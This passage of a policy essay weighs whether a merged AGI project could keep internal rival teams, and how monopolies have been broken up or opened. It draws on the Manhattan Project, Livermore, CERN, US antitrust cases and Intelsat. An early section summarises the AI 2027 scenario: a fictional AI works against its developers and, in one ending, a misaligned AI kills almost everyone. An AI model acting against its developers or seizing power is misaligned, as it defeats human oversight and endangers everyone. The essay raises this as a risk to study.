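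These games are useful for finding problems that a treaty's drafters might have missed, but they cannot measure how often such problems would occur. The designers chose how fast AI would improve and what would count as a catastrophe, and the facilitators interpreted the players' moves, so if three-quarters of the games had ended in disaster, that would not mean the world had a 75% chance of one. The organisers also did not randomly assign some groups to a world with one developer and others to a world with five, so the games cannot show whether a merger would have helped.

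### The merger in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is a written scenario with two endings. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI has begun to automate research and shows signs of working against its developers. In one ending, OpenBrain and the US government keep racing with China, and a misaligned AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down.

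In the slowdown ending, the US government merges the leading American projects, which gives OpenBrain much more computing power and lets it spend time on safety without losing its lead. Outside researchers join the work, and the project switches to models whose written reasoning people can follow. The project then aligns a superintelligence. China's AI is misaligned but weaker, so the American side can strike a deal with it.

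A small committee of senior OpenBrain and government officials then has control, because the superintelligence is aligned to them. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that this committee could easily take over the world. In their story, it mostly chooses to do good and gives the public access to a superintelligent adviser. They do not present the ending as a recommendation, and they say that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and includes many actions they do not endorse.

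The scenario suggests that a merger could prevent a catastrophe and still leave everyone dependent on the goodwill of a few people. It cannot show how likely either result is, because the writers decided that the alignment work would succeed and that the committee would behave well. It also combines several changes that governments could make separately. For example, outside researchers could examine the models of five competing companies, and those companies could agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. In the story, the merger itself provides the extra computing power and the lead over China, and it also leaves the committee without an American rival.

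## Keeping rival approaches alive inside large projects

A merged project like the one in *AI 2027* could still contain rival approaches if its director paid several teams to try different safety methods and look for faults in one another's models. Governments have run large projects in roughly this way before, and some of the alternatives lasted for decades, though their survival depended largely on who had the power to shut them down.

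### Several routes to one bomb

The Manhattan Project, the US Army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, needed a material that could sustain a chain reaction and a device to set it off. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) describes how the project's leaders pursued several versions of each. One material was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate. The other was plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg had discovered only in 1941. It had to be made in reactors, and the project began making it as a backup in case separating the uranium took too long.

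By 1941, scientists had identified seven ways to separate uranium isotopes. Five still looked equally promising in May 1942, when James Conant, one of the atomic bomb programme's scientific leaders, warned that anyone who dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The project soon narrowed the list to two: electromagnetic separation, which used magnets to bend the paths of lighter atoms more sharply, and gaseous diffusion, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers that lighter molecules crossed slightly faster.

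The Los Alamos laboratory worked on several bomb designs. Most of the effort went into a gun that fired one piece of material into another. A small group worked on implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core of plutonium, and a smaller one studied a fusion bomb that nobody expected to finish during the war.

By the spring of 1944 the main approaches were failing. Neither separation method had enriched uranium sufficiently, so the project didn't have enough to use in its gun design, which fired one piece of bomb material into another. In April, Los Alamos received its first reactor-made plutonium and found that the atoms split spontaneously five times as often as in earlier samples. In a gun, the plutonium would start reacting before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. The project would soon have plutonium but had no workable design for it.

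Implosion gave the project a way to use its plutonium. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around it in two weeks, and the project tested an implosion bomb in July 1945. He also ended work on the plutonium gun in a way that kept the decision reversible and used few resources. He wrote to General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, that the new measurements might be wrong, so the laboratory would keep the essential staff and equipment for the next month. This would let it restart the work with a delay of no more than a month.

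The uranium work needed help from outside the project, which had rejected another separation method, thermal diffusion, at the start. The physicist Philip Abelson had continued working on that method independently for the Navy, and in June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich the uranium slightly before it went to the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. By April 1945 the best arrangement was to pass uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation. Lenfle thinks treating the methods as stages instead of competitors very probably saved the uranium route. If Groves had controlled all American research on separation in 1942 and had shut down Abelson's work to avoid duplication, he would have had no Navy plant to copy.

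### Why the duplication was affordable

Groves could pay for so many methods because President Roosevelt gave him almost unlimited resources. Groves also feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so he worried more about delay than waste. If one method was good and another was promising, he wanted to build both. He had little basis for choosing between them anyway. In October 1942 scientists told him that their estimate of the material needed for each bomb was correct to within a factor of ten, so if they said 100 pounds, he might need ten pounds or 1,000.

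Keeping alternatives open did not require paying for all of them indefinitely. According to Lenfle, researchers at RAND later concluded that the benefit of extra attempts falls rapidly after three or four. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) describes continuing several approaches only until a clear choice is possible. The uranium methods were unusually easy to combine because they all produced the same material at different levels of enrichment. Two methods of aligning an AI, by contrast, might interfere with each other.

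The time pressure on the bomb project is a problem for supporters of an AI merger. Lenfle thinks that, with more time, the bomb's managers would probably have done more basic research before developing anything. If a merger ended the AI race, its director would lose Groves's main reason for paying for several methods at once. The director could still argue, with good reason, that nobody knows which safety method will work, but a finance ministry might find that less persuasive than wartime urgency.

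The Manhattan Project also had one aim and, in practice, one boss. Its teams competed over how to make a bomb, and none of them had the job of arguing that the project should stop. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed the original reason for the hurry, but the United States was still at war with Japan, and the project went ahead with its test two months later. A director who wanted several routes to AGI might still not listen to a team that thought nobody should build it yet.

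### A competitor for Los Alamos

After the war, Los Alamos was the only American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and in January 1950 President Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller and his allies in the Air Force wanted a second laboratory to speed up the work. Their main opponents were Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons.

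In the traditional account, Teller was fighting a complacent agency that wanted to protect its existing laboratory. Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, calls this account partisan and incomplete, though he was the Livermore laboratory's historian. There were sensible objections to a second laboratory, which would be expensive and would need experienced scientists, many of whom were at Los Alamos. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a history of the early hydrogen bomb programme, reports that Teller and his colleagues recognised two obvious technical obstacles, a lack of computing and of tritium, a fusion fuel. A second laboratory would have faced the same shortages. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam also found a workable principle for the bomb in March 1951, before the second laboratory existed.

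Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, made the plan much cheaper. He already had a site, a former naval air station at Livermore where his engineers were building a giant accelerator to produce bomb materials. The accelerator failed, but some of his young physicists had used the site to prepare measurements for a 1951 weapons test, and the measurements had gone very well. Oppenheimer and Dean both later testified that the site and the young staff helped change their minds.

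Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 people and a projected budget of $600,000. Its initial job was mostly to support Los Alamos, but it soon tested its own designs, including some based on ideas that Los Alamos had passed over. Tests of these designs in 1953 and 1954 produced explosions so small that some observers called them "fizzles". The Atomic Energy Commission kept funding the laboratory, which by 1954 had well over 1,000 staff and a budget of $14 million, double that of the year before. Its designs improved, and it later won a contract for the Titan missile, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*.

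Livermore is an encouraging precedent for undoing a monopoly, because the government created a competitor without breaking up Los Alamos. However, Livermore could start quickly because Lawrence had a group of trained physicists outside Los Alamos. If all the frontier AI developers merged, there might be no similar group to recruit.

Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, points out that AI's main developers, their intellectual property and the investment are all private, unlike in the Manhattan Project. Competing AI laboratories already exist, so a government that wants them does not need to create them. If it merged them and later wanted a rival to the merged laboratory, as Livermore was to Los Alamos, it would have to pay to recreate one.

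### Better checking and more weapons

The two weapons laboratories had almost identical missions but developed different strategies. Sybil Francis's 1995 thesis, *Warhead politics*, attributes this partly to an informal rule against duplicating each other's work and partly to Livermore's position as the second laboratory. Congress supported the competition. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, rivals choose projects that are too similar, so a rule against duplication could be useful inside a merged AI project.

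The rivalry also made it easier for outsiders to learn about problems. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied the laboratories, told Washington Monthly that his best option for learning what was wrong with NIF, Livermore's giant laser, was to ask people at Los Alamos. But a rival can be wrong. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists reviewed the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, and advised against building it because they mistakenly thought it was unsafe. Los Alamos took the review as an insult. An AI project would need someone outside both teams to judge such disputes.

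Historians cited by the magazine think the rivalry was worth its costs, partly because it armed the United States against the Soviet Union sooner. In *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011), Francis thinks competition between the laboratories drove innovation in the arms race at least as much as competition with the Soviet Union did. These views are compatible, since getting weapons sooner could both strengthen the United States and add to the arms build-up.

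Rival AI teams inside a merged project could therefore keep racing, as Davidson and Hadshar warned. The weapons laboratories competed for work on new missiles, so they had a reason to propose new warheads. Two AI teams that competed for computing power by building more capable models would probably propose new models for the same reason. A funder could instead reward the teams for finding faults, although a team might then exaggerate the faults it found.

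The government could also combine the rivals' work. *U.S. to develop new hydrogen bomb*, a 2007 Los Angeles Times article, reported plans for a warhead with design features from Livermore, Los Alamos and a third laboratory, Sandia, with Livermore apparently in the lead. Combining the work may produce a better design, but it leaves fewer experts who can review the result without reviewing their own work.

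Checks on a weapon's design also do nothing to restrain the person who decides whether to use it. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone, however many laboratories have examined the warhead. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a War on the Rocks essay, Gibbons (2026) compares this with the power AI company heads have to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. She thinks nuclear analogies are misguiding AI policy, but finds this one useful as a warning about giving one person so much responsibility. One difference she notes is that a released model causes harm later, when other people misuse it.

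That difference makes checking before release more important. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, a government cannot recall the copies the way it can withdraw a faulty warhead from storage. Rival teams inside a merged project might find a dangerous ability in time and still have no way to stop the director from releasing the model. They would need a vote on releases, or at least the right to take their findings to someone outside the project.

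### Two detectors on one accelerator

CERN, whose name many AI proposals borrow, has a gentler form of rivalry. Two of the detectors at its Large Hadron Collider, ATLAS and CMS, search for many of the same particles in proton collisions. The accelerator cost several times as much as either detector, so CERN's members share the most expensive equipment and duplicate the part that is most useful for checking results.

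The detectors have different designs, and each team has its own members, analysis software and elected leaders. Most of the money for the detectors comes from the national agencies that fund the participating institutes, so CERN's director could not easily close one team to save money. The teams normally keep their results from each other until they are ready to announce them. They often also hide the most important data from their own analysts until they have settled on a method, which makes it harder to adjust the method to get the answer they want.

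In July 2012 both teams announced that they had found a new particle, which proved to be the Higgs boson. Each had a signal so strong that random noise would produce one like it only about once in 3.5 million tries. A single detector with twice as much data could have given similar statistical evidence, but if it had a fault, more data might only have repeated the error. With two detectors, it was much less likely that the same fault had produced both results.

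The two teams could still make the same mistake, because they use the same accelerator and some of the same simulation software. Chance can also mislead both teams at once. In December 2015 both reported hints of a particle about six times as heavy as the Higgs boson, and the hints disappeared when they collected more data the next year. AI teams that shared a pre-trained model would have a bigger problem, because they would share its flaws.

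Control of CERN is also unusually dispersed. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, which decides by simple majority, according to Chatham House. No country has close to the 52% of votes that MacAskill's draft would give the United States.

But CERN has never had to protect a rivalry over something secret or commercially decisive. If ATLAS had found the Higgs boson a year before CMS, it could not have used the discovery to take CMS's funding or break into its computers. Seifert, in an essay on CERN's origins that he labels as roughly propaganda, writes that its main organiser, the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, turned down a post in Chicago in 1946 because the secrecy there shocked him. Seifert also suggests that American officials supported a laboratory without reactors partly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. If so, CERN was able to be open because governments had kept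 the most dangerous work out of it. A joint AGI project would do such work itself, and would have to hide its model weights from thieves while letting rival teams examine them.

### Who could end the rivalry

The Manhattan Project's alternative approaches depended on Groves and Oppenheimer, who could start, combine or stop them as the evidence changed. This worked well while both men wanted alternatives. Livermore and the CERN teams had more protection because they had their own leaders. The director of Los Alamos could not close Livermore after its first failures, and neither CERN team can order the other to drop an inconvenient result.

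Rival teams within a merged AI project would need separate resources as well as separate leaders. A team with its own director but no guaranteed computing power would have to ask the project's management for permission to test a rival method. People outside the project would therefore have to set each team's budget, which would need to include computing power as well as money. They could also require the teams to start from different pre-trained models, though this would give up some of the savings from merging.

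The funder would also have to want the disagreement. Congress supported competition between the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the Atomic Energy Commission paid for Livermore through two years of disappointing tests. A treaty could guarantee a second AI team's budget for a similar period, but it would be hard to guarantee that the team's funders would listen to bad news. If a small group captured both the project and the government that paid for it, the group would have reason to close the second team early on.

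## How private technology monopolies were broken up or opened

If the rival teams inside a merged AI project failed to restrain it, a government might try to break the project up or open its technology to outsiders. The United States has tried both with private technology companies. It has rarely won a break-up, and its major cases have all taken years.

The main law, the Sherman Act of 1890, allows a company to be a monopoly but forbids it to gain or keep that position by unfair means, such as shutting out competitors. A court that finds a violation can order *divestiture*, which forces the company to separate part of its business under an independent owner. The court can also make the company license its patents or follow conduct rules, such as treating rivals' products like its own.

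### How often break-ups happen

Kovacic (1989), in *Failed Expectations*, counted 145 federal suits against monopolies between 1890 and 1988, of which 34 (23%) ended in substantial divestiture. Kovacic interpreted "substantial" broadly. Richard Posner, whom he cites, used a stricter standard and found that 24 of the 118 suits the Justice Department had concluded by 1974 (20%) ended in substantial divestiture.

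Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, looked only at the 336 civil cases up to 1996 that the government won or settled. Of these, 172 led to conduct rules, 69 to compulsory licensing and 95 to structural changes. Only 63 of the structural changes involved divestiture or the dissolution of an organisation. In 43 of those 63 cases, firms had coordinated their prices, and a court could sometimes end the arrangement just by dissolving their trade association. Another 17 concerned mergers, and only three involved a company that had become dominant without merging or conspiring. Crandall had been a consultant to Microsoft, which was then fighting a break-up order, so he had a reason to present break-ups as rare and ineffective. But he lists all 95 cases, so others can check his count.

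The merger cases are probably the best comparison for a merged AI project. Crandall notes that courts can separate recently merged companies much more easily than divide a company that grew as one. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, the dominant oil refiner, by distributing shares in companies that already existed inside it. An AI merger would therefore be easiest to undo in its first months, while the original companies still had their own staff and code. But people would also know least then about whether the merger was working.

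Neither count is a random sample of monopolies, because governments chose which ones to fight. Both counts leave out monopolies that faded before anyone sued and those whose political allies protected them from a suit. According to Kovacic, most suits came in three waves (1904–1920, 1937–1956 and 1969–1982), each after years in which officials tolerated large companies. A company's chance of facing a suit therefore depended partly on when it became dominant. An AI project that had captured its own government would be very unlikely to face a suit.

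With that caution, Kovacic's 23% can serve as a rough chance of undoing a bad merger in the earlier merge-or-wait example. On that figure, if a later merger had an 80% chance of being possible, the government should wait if the risk of disaster in the meantime was below 25%. This counts a break-up after ten years as a success, which may be much too generous for AI.

### The decree that opened Bell's patents

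AT&T owned the Bell System, which ran most American telephone services. Its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment, and its laboratory, Bell Labs, invented the transistor. In 1949 the government sued to break up the system, alleging that Bell's telephone companies had exclusive contracts to buy from Western Electric and that Bell refused to license its patents to competitors.

The two sides settled in 1956 with a consent decree, a court order both parties accept. AT&T stayed whole, but it had to license all its existing patents without royalties and keep out of every industry except telecommunications. This made 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all unexpired American patents, free to use. Of these, 58% were mainly useful outside telecommunications because Bell Labs did so much basic and wartime research.

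In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured later invention that built on Bell's patents by counting how often other companies' patents cited them. They compared these counts with citations to exactly matched patents that had other owners and were not affected by the decree. If citations rose only for Bell's patents, the decree was the likely cause.

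Citations to Bell's patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000, over the first five years. More than two-thirds of the increase came from young companies, small companies and individual inventors, who are usually less able than large firms to negotiate a licence. The size of the effect is uncertain, since an earlier version of the study, *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, put it at 7%. Inventors might also have cited Bell more freely once they no longer risked having to pay royalties. However, total patents rose by 25% in fields with newly free Bell patents, compared with similar fields without them, so the decree probably led to new inventions as well as new citations.

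Almost none of this happened in telecommunications, the industry the government had sued over. Bell still owned the local telephone companies, and they refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric had not made, so competitors could legally copy Bell's technology but could not sell the result to Bell's customers. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chip maker Intel, later said that the suit had helped the semiconductor industry get started. The decree therefore helped create new industries but left the old monopoly in place. Kovacic quotes the economist F. M. Scherer's broader conclusion that compulsory patent licensing has not significantly reduced concentration.

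Something similar might happen if a merged AI project had to sell its older model weights, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest for a runaway leader. Outside companies might use the weights to build medical or engineering tools, while the project remained the only frontier developer. Opening an AI project would also be harder than opening Bell's patents. Patents are public, so Bell's competitors could already read how the inventions worked and needed only permission to use them. An AI developer keeps its weights and training methods secret, so it would have to hand them over.

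### Breaking up the Bell System

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in November 1974. By then the Bell System employed a million people, provided over 85% of both local and long-distance telephone services, and held 82% of the equipment market. Companies such as MCI wanted to sell long-distance calls, but they could reach most callers only through Bell's local networks. The government accused Bell of refusing to connect these companies and other manufacturers' equipment, and of steering its own purchases to Western Electric.

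The AT&T antitrust trial began in 1981. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) recount in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* that the Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration pressed William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, to settle, but he said he would litigate it "to the eyeballs". AT&T's directors authorised negotiations at the end of the year, and on 8 January 1982 the company agreed to give up its local telephone companies. These became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. They had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms and could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs.

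The whole process took just over nine years, but dividing AT&T, a company of a million people, took less than two once it had agreed to the separation. The local companies were already distinct businesses under state regulators, which must have helped.

The break-up succeeded where the 1956 decree had failed. Western Electric's share of the Bell companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, and the number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987. Watzinger and Schnitzer also compared patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar technologies where it had not. They estimate that the break-up raised patenting in Bell's fields by 19% a year, with a plausible range of 7% to 31%. Inventors also worked on a wider range of technologies. Patenting by the former Bell companies fell by about a quarter,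 but their number of important patents did not fall. Critics had feared that the break-up would ruin Bell Labs, so this is some reassurance that splitting a merged AI project would not destroy its research.

Crandall agrees that the break-up increased competition, but calls it overkill. He thinks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated long-distance calls, could have achieved the same results by requiring equal access to the local networks. Watzinger and Schnitzer reply that regulators had tried many conduct rules before 1984, and that the break-up increased innovation beyond what those rules had achieved. This is a good answer, but it does not prove that a stricter rule would have failed. The break-up also needed a lot of supervision. For the first eight years, companies filed 35 to 40 requests a year for exemptions from the decree, and by 1993 the average pending request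 was about four years old. Congress ended the decree in 1996.

Much of the industry then recombined. Southwestern Bell, one of the seven regional companies, renamed itself SBC and bought two of the others, Pacific Telesis in 1997 and Ameritech in 1999. In 2005 it bought AT&T itself and took its name, and in 2006 it bought BellSouth. Bell Atlantic merged with NYNEX in 1997 and became Verizon after buying the telephone company GTE in 2000. Qwest bought the seventh, US West, the same year. By the end of 2006 the seven companies had three owners, two of which had also bought the largest long-distance companies.

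But the mergers did not restore the old monopoly. By then the telephone companies had to compete with cable and mobile networks, and the equipment business stayed separate because AT&T had spun off Western Electric and Bell Labs as Lucent in 1996. New competitors had also had more than a decade to grow before the pieces merged again. If a government broke up an AI project and the pieces could merge again after a year, new developers would have far less time to establish themselves.

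### IBM and Microsoft

The government sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolising the computer industry. It dropped the case 13 years later, on the same day it announced the AT&T settlement. The legal scholar Robert Bork called the case "the Antitrust Division's Vietnam". Kovacic reports that the trial lasted 700 days and produced a transcript of more than 104,000 pages. The Justice Department spent nearly $17 million, not counting expert witnesses, and IBM probably spent several times as much.

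The industry had changed in the meantime. According to Crandall, in 1982 IBM sold none of the products it had offered in 1969 and was struggling to compete with Apple in personal computers. Any plan to divide the company around its old mainframe business would have been out of date.

A failed suit can still affect a company's behaviour. Kovacic cites a 1978 book in which Don Waldman concluded that suits threatening divestiture had led some dominant firms to act in ways that made it easier for competitors to enter. In 1969, while the government's case against it was pending, IBM began to price much of its software separately from its computers, which helped independent software companies. It is hard to establish how much the suit influenced this decision, because IBM also had commercial reasons for it.

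Microsoft came closer to a break-up. The Justice Department and a group of states sued it in May 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, particularly against internet browsers. In June 2000 Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into one company for Windows and another for most of its other software. An appeals court agreed in 2001 that Microsoft had broken the law, but it overturned the break-up and took the case away from Jackson, who had talked to reporters about it.

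The Justice Department, under a new administration, then stopped seeking a break-up and settled. A court approved most of the settlement in November 2002. Microsoft had to publish technical information that other companies needed to make their software work with Windows, and it could not punish computer makers for promoting rival products. These rules lasted until 2011. The break-up order never took effect, so Microsoft stayed whole.

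The appeals court also made later break-ups harder to win. It said that before ordering a break-up, a judge should find a "significant causal connection" between the company's illegal conduct and its monopoly. The government must therefore show that the company would probably not have become or remained so dominant if it had obeyed the law.

### Google and Meta

That test helped Google in September 2026. The Justice Department had sued it in January 2023 over its systems for selling advertising on other companies' websites. Google owns both the leading software that websites use to offer advertising space and AdX, the exchange where advertisers bid for it. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two together. The government wanted Google to sell AdX, but she imposed conduct rules instead.

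According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, Brinkema relied on the causation requirement and found that lawful factors had contributed to Google's position. Google must let rival software receive AdX bids on equal terms and give websites more data about how it chooses advertisements. A monitor will be able to inspect Google's documents and source code, and the rules will last six years. Montoya, a critic of the decision, argues in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business* (2026) that the case changes very little for Google's monopolies.

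Practical problems also counted against a sale. Brinkema called it potentially "incredibly messy and highly risky", and ABC Money's *Google defeats DOJ bid to force ad tech sale* (2026) reports that nobody had identified a credible buyer. She also held that a lack of trust alone could not justify divestiture, according to National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*. A government that suspected the leaders of a merged AI project of planning to misuse it might have little evidence beyond its own distrust, at least until they acted. The Justice Department has not ruled out an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

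The government's older case against Google, filed in 2020, concerns its search engine. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally kept its monopoly through contracts that made its search engine the default on phones. Nylen reports in *Google to appeal U.S. court ruling of illegal monopoly in search* that Google pays more than $20 billion a year for these deals. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He let it keep paying for default placement, but banned exclusive deals for search and AI products, required companies to rebid the default contracts every year, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

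Those remedies took effect in February 2026, but by late May Google had not yet been required to share any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The committee overseeing the process had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified. Google wants the courts to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI, arguing that their products did not exist in the period the case covered. Google is appealing the whole ruling, while the Justice Department and most of the states are appealing for stronger remedies. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the department and Google jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as 9 December 2026.

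The case against Meta was an attempt to undo mergers that regulators had allowed. The company, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal antitrust agencies, sued to separate them. Judge James Boasberg rejected the case in November 2025. He found that Meta faced too much competition from TikTok and YouTube to have a monopoly, and that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends.

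The FTC has appealed, and in October 2026 was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the suit, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). An FTC official complained to reporters that Boasberg had considered only Meta's market position at the time of the trial, according to Gulf News' *Monopoly case*. If the appeals court upholds his approach, a company might illegally buy up its competitors and escape a break-up because its market changed before the trial. The FTC sued eight years after the Instagram purchase. A government that wanted the option to undo an AI merger would have to schedule its review much earlier.

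### Court orders and new technology

The table shows how long each case took, from the filing of the suit to the remedy, the dismissal or the trial judge's decision. For the 1974 suit, the end point is the completed break-up.

| Case | Suit began | Result | Years taken | What changed the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 1949 | Free patent licences in 1956 | 7 | Licensing and a limit on its business |
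| AT&T | 1974 | Settlement in 1982, break-up in 1984 | 9 | Divestiture |
| IBM | 1969 | Government dropped the case in 1982 | 13 | No legal remedy |
| Microsoft | 1998 | Break-up order overturned in 2001, settlement approved in 2002 | 4½ | Conduct rules |
| Google search | 2020 | Remedies in 2025, under appeal | 5 | Conduct rules and data sharing |
| Google advertising | 2023 | Remedies ruling in 2026 | 3½ | Conduct rules |
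| Meta | 2020 | Meta won in 2025, under appeal | 5 | No legal remedy |

Only one of the seven suits led to divestiture, but several of the companies sued lost some of their power because customers moved to a new technology. Personal computers weakened IBM's position while the suit over mainframes was still going on, and short videos changed Meta's competition. Smartphones later made Windows less important, although the conduct rules may have made it easier for other companies to challenge Microsoft.

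Standard Oil shows how hard it can be to separate the two causes. According to Crandall, its competitors sold only about 15% of refined products in 1899, but by 1911 they supplied 34% of the gasoline and nearly 70% of the fuel oil. New oilfields in Texas, Oklahoma and California had let them grow before the break-up. He finds that the break-up had no discernible effect on prices or output. Watzinger and Schnitzer, however, find that patenting in oil technologies rose by about 15% afterwards, compared with other technologies. Both findings could be right, since a break-up can encourage invention without making oil cheaper for years.

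New technology could weaken an AI monopoly only if outsiders were free to develop it. Apple, for example, did not need IBM's permission to sell a personal computer. Several designs for a merged AI project would forbid outsiders to train frontier models, so a start-up with a better method might have to give it to the project or leave it unused. A ban on only very large training runs would leave more room for someone to find an approach that needs less compute. But if that approach produced dangerous AI, the government would probably want to extend the ban to it.

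### When AI changes faster than the courts

All of these companies depended on customers and staff they did not control, and they eventually obeyed the courts. A highly automated AI project might be harder to compel, and even if it obeyed every order, it could change faster than a court could act.

The fastest case in the table, over Google's advertising business, took 43 months to reach a ruling on remedies. Gan's model of an AI race gives a rough idea of whether that would be fast enough. In its baseline, the takeoff period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, lasts 27.7 months with two racing developers and 69 months with only one.

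Suppose the government filed suit at the start of that period. If the merged project had no rival and slowed down as its supporters hoped, a case as fast as the advertising one would finish about two years before the period ended. If the project was racing one Chinese developer, the case would finish more than a year after the period ended. A case as long as AT&T's, which took 109 months, would finish too late in both scenarios. These figures depend on Gan's assumptions, but they suggest that a merger would be harder to reverse if the race continued than if the merger had worked as intended.

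Most of the delay in AT&T's case came from the dispute over whether to break the company up. A legislature could avoid much of this delay if the law that created the merged project also set an expiry date and specified how to divide the staff, chips and weights. It might have to do so, because the Sherman Act would be of little use against a project that got its monopoly from a statute rather than through illegal conduct. Shareholders in the original companies could receive shares in the successors, as Standard Oil's and AT&T's shareholders did, so the government would not need to find a buyer.

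The successors would also need to be workable companies on the day they separated, which means the project would have to keep several research teams that could each train a model without the others. Even then, a separation as slow as AT&T's would take nearly two years, so the law would have to start the process well before anyone knew whether the merger had failed.

Courts can act faster when they only need to stop something. A judge can issue a temporary order within days or weeks, for example to prevent a project from deploying a model while the case continues. A court could also order the project to share its weights with other developers, which would be quicker than dividing its staff and buildings. But if the project kept its researchers and most of its chips, the other developers would get its current model while the project was already training the next one.

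## How monopolies created by governments and treaties were opened

Most of the companies in those court cases became dominant through their own growth and deals. A merged AI project would instead get its monopoly from a law or a treaty, so governments could end it by changing the rules, without having to prove that anyone had broken them. Governments have opened at least three such monopolies: Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide communications satellite system; the American government's control of civilian nuclear energy; and United Launch Alliance, which for years was the only company allowed to launch large American military satellites.

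### Intelsat's interim terms

In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company in which the president appointed three of the 15 directors. According to Hadshar and MacAskill's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), American officials wanted a quick success in the space race and wanted to stop AT&T from building its own system, which would have served mainly rich countries. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own the satellites jointly, and Comsat managed it.

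Each member's votes were proportional to its share of the investment. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the American share as 61%. Forethought's figure of 60.1% seems to be an error. Later members could hold at most 17% in total, which kept the American share above half.

Comsat could therefore pass ordinary decisions alone. It needed the support of members with at least another 12.5% of the votes for 14 kinds of important decision. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so Comsat had to win over some Europeans too. But for certain urgent matters, such as the choice of satellites for the first global system, the extra support required fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Comsat and those three countries could then outvote a united Europe.

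A member could leave Intelsat with three months' notice if it paid what it owed. But members could use the inventions from Intelsat's contracts free of charge only for Intelsat's own system, so a country that left could not use them to build a rival system.

The 1964 terms were explicitly temporary. Intelsat's governing committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of receiving the committee's report. Members would try to bring the new terms into force by 1 January 1970. If they missed that date, the interim terms would continue, so any country that liked those terms had a reason to delay, as it might under MacAskill's draft treaty.

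INTELSAT's members missed the date for permanent terms by three years. Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, recalled in an interview for Comsat History that a colleague had expected to finish in one conference, but the talks took 27 months. According to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, the terms took effect on 12 February 1973, after two-thirds of the members, holding at least two-thirds of the investment shares, had joined. The United States held more than half of the shares and could have blocked the terms, but it accepted a 40% cap on its votes, and Comsat gave up management of the system by 1979.

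Hadshar and MacAskill think the United States knowingly traded later influence for speed and early control. It got the interim agreement signed only two years after the 1962 Act. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Early control also let the United States choose satellites in high, fixed positions above the equator, which suited poorer countries because these satellites worked with cheaper ground stations.

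Hadshar and MacAskill conclude that governments can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and that this can benefit both the United States and its allies. They don't claim that a joint AGI project is a good idea, or that Intelsat is a better model than CERN. They acknowledge that AGI would matter far more to armies than Intelsat's satellites did, which would make sharing it harder. But the United States depends more on its allies for AI, particularly for chips, than it did for satellites, so the allies could demand better terms.

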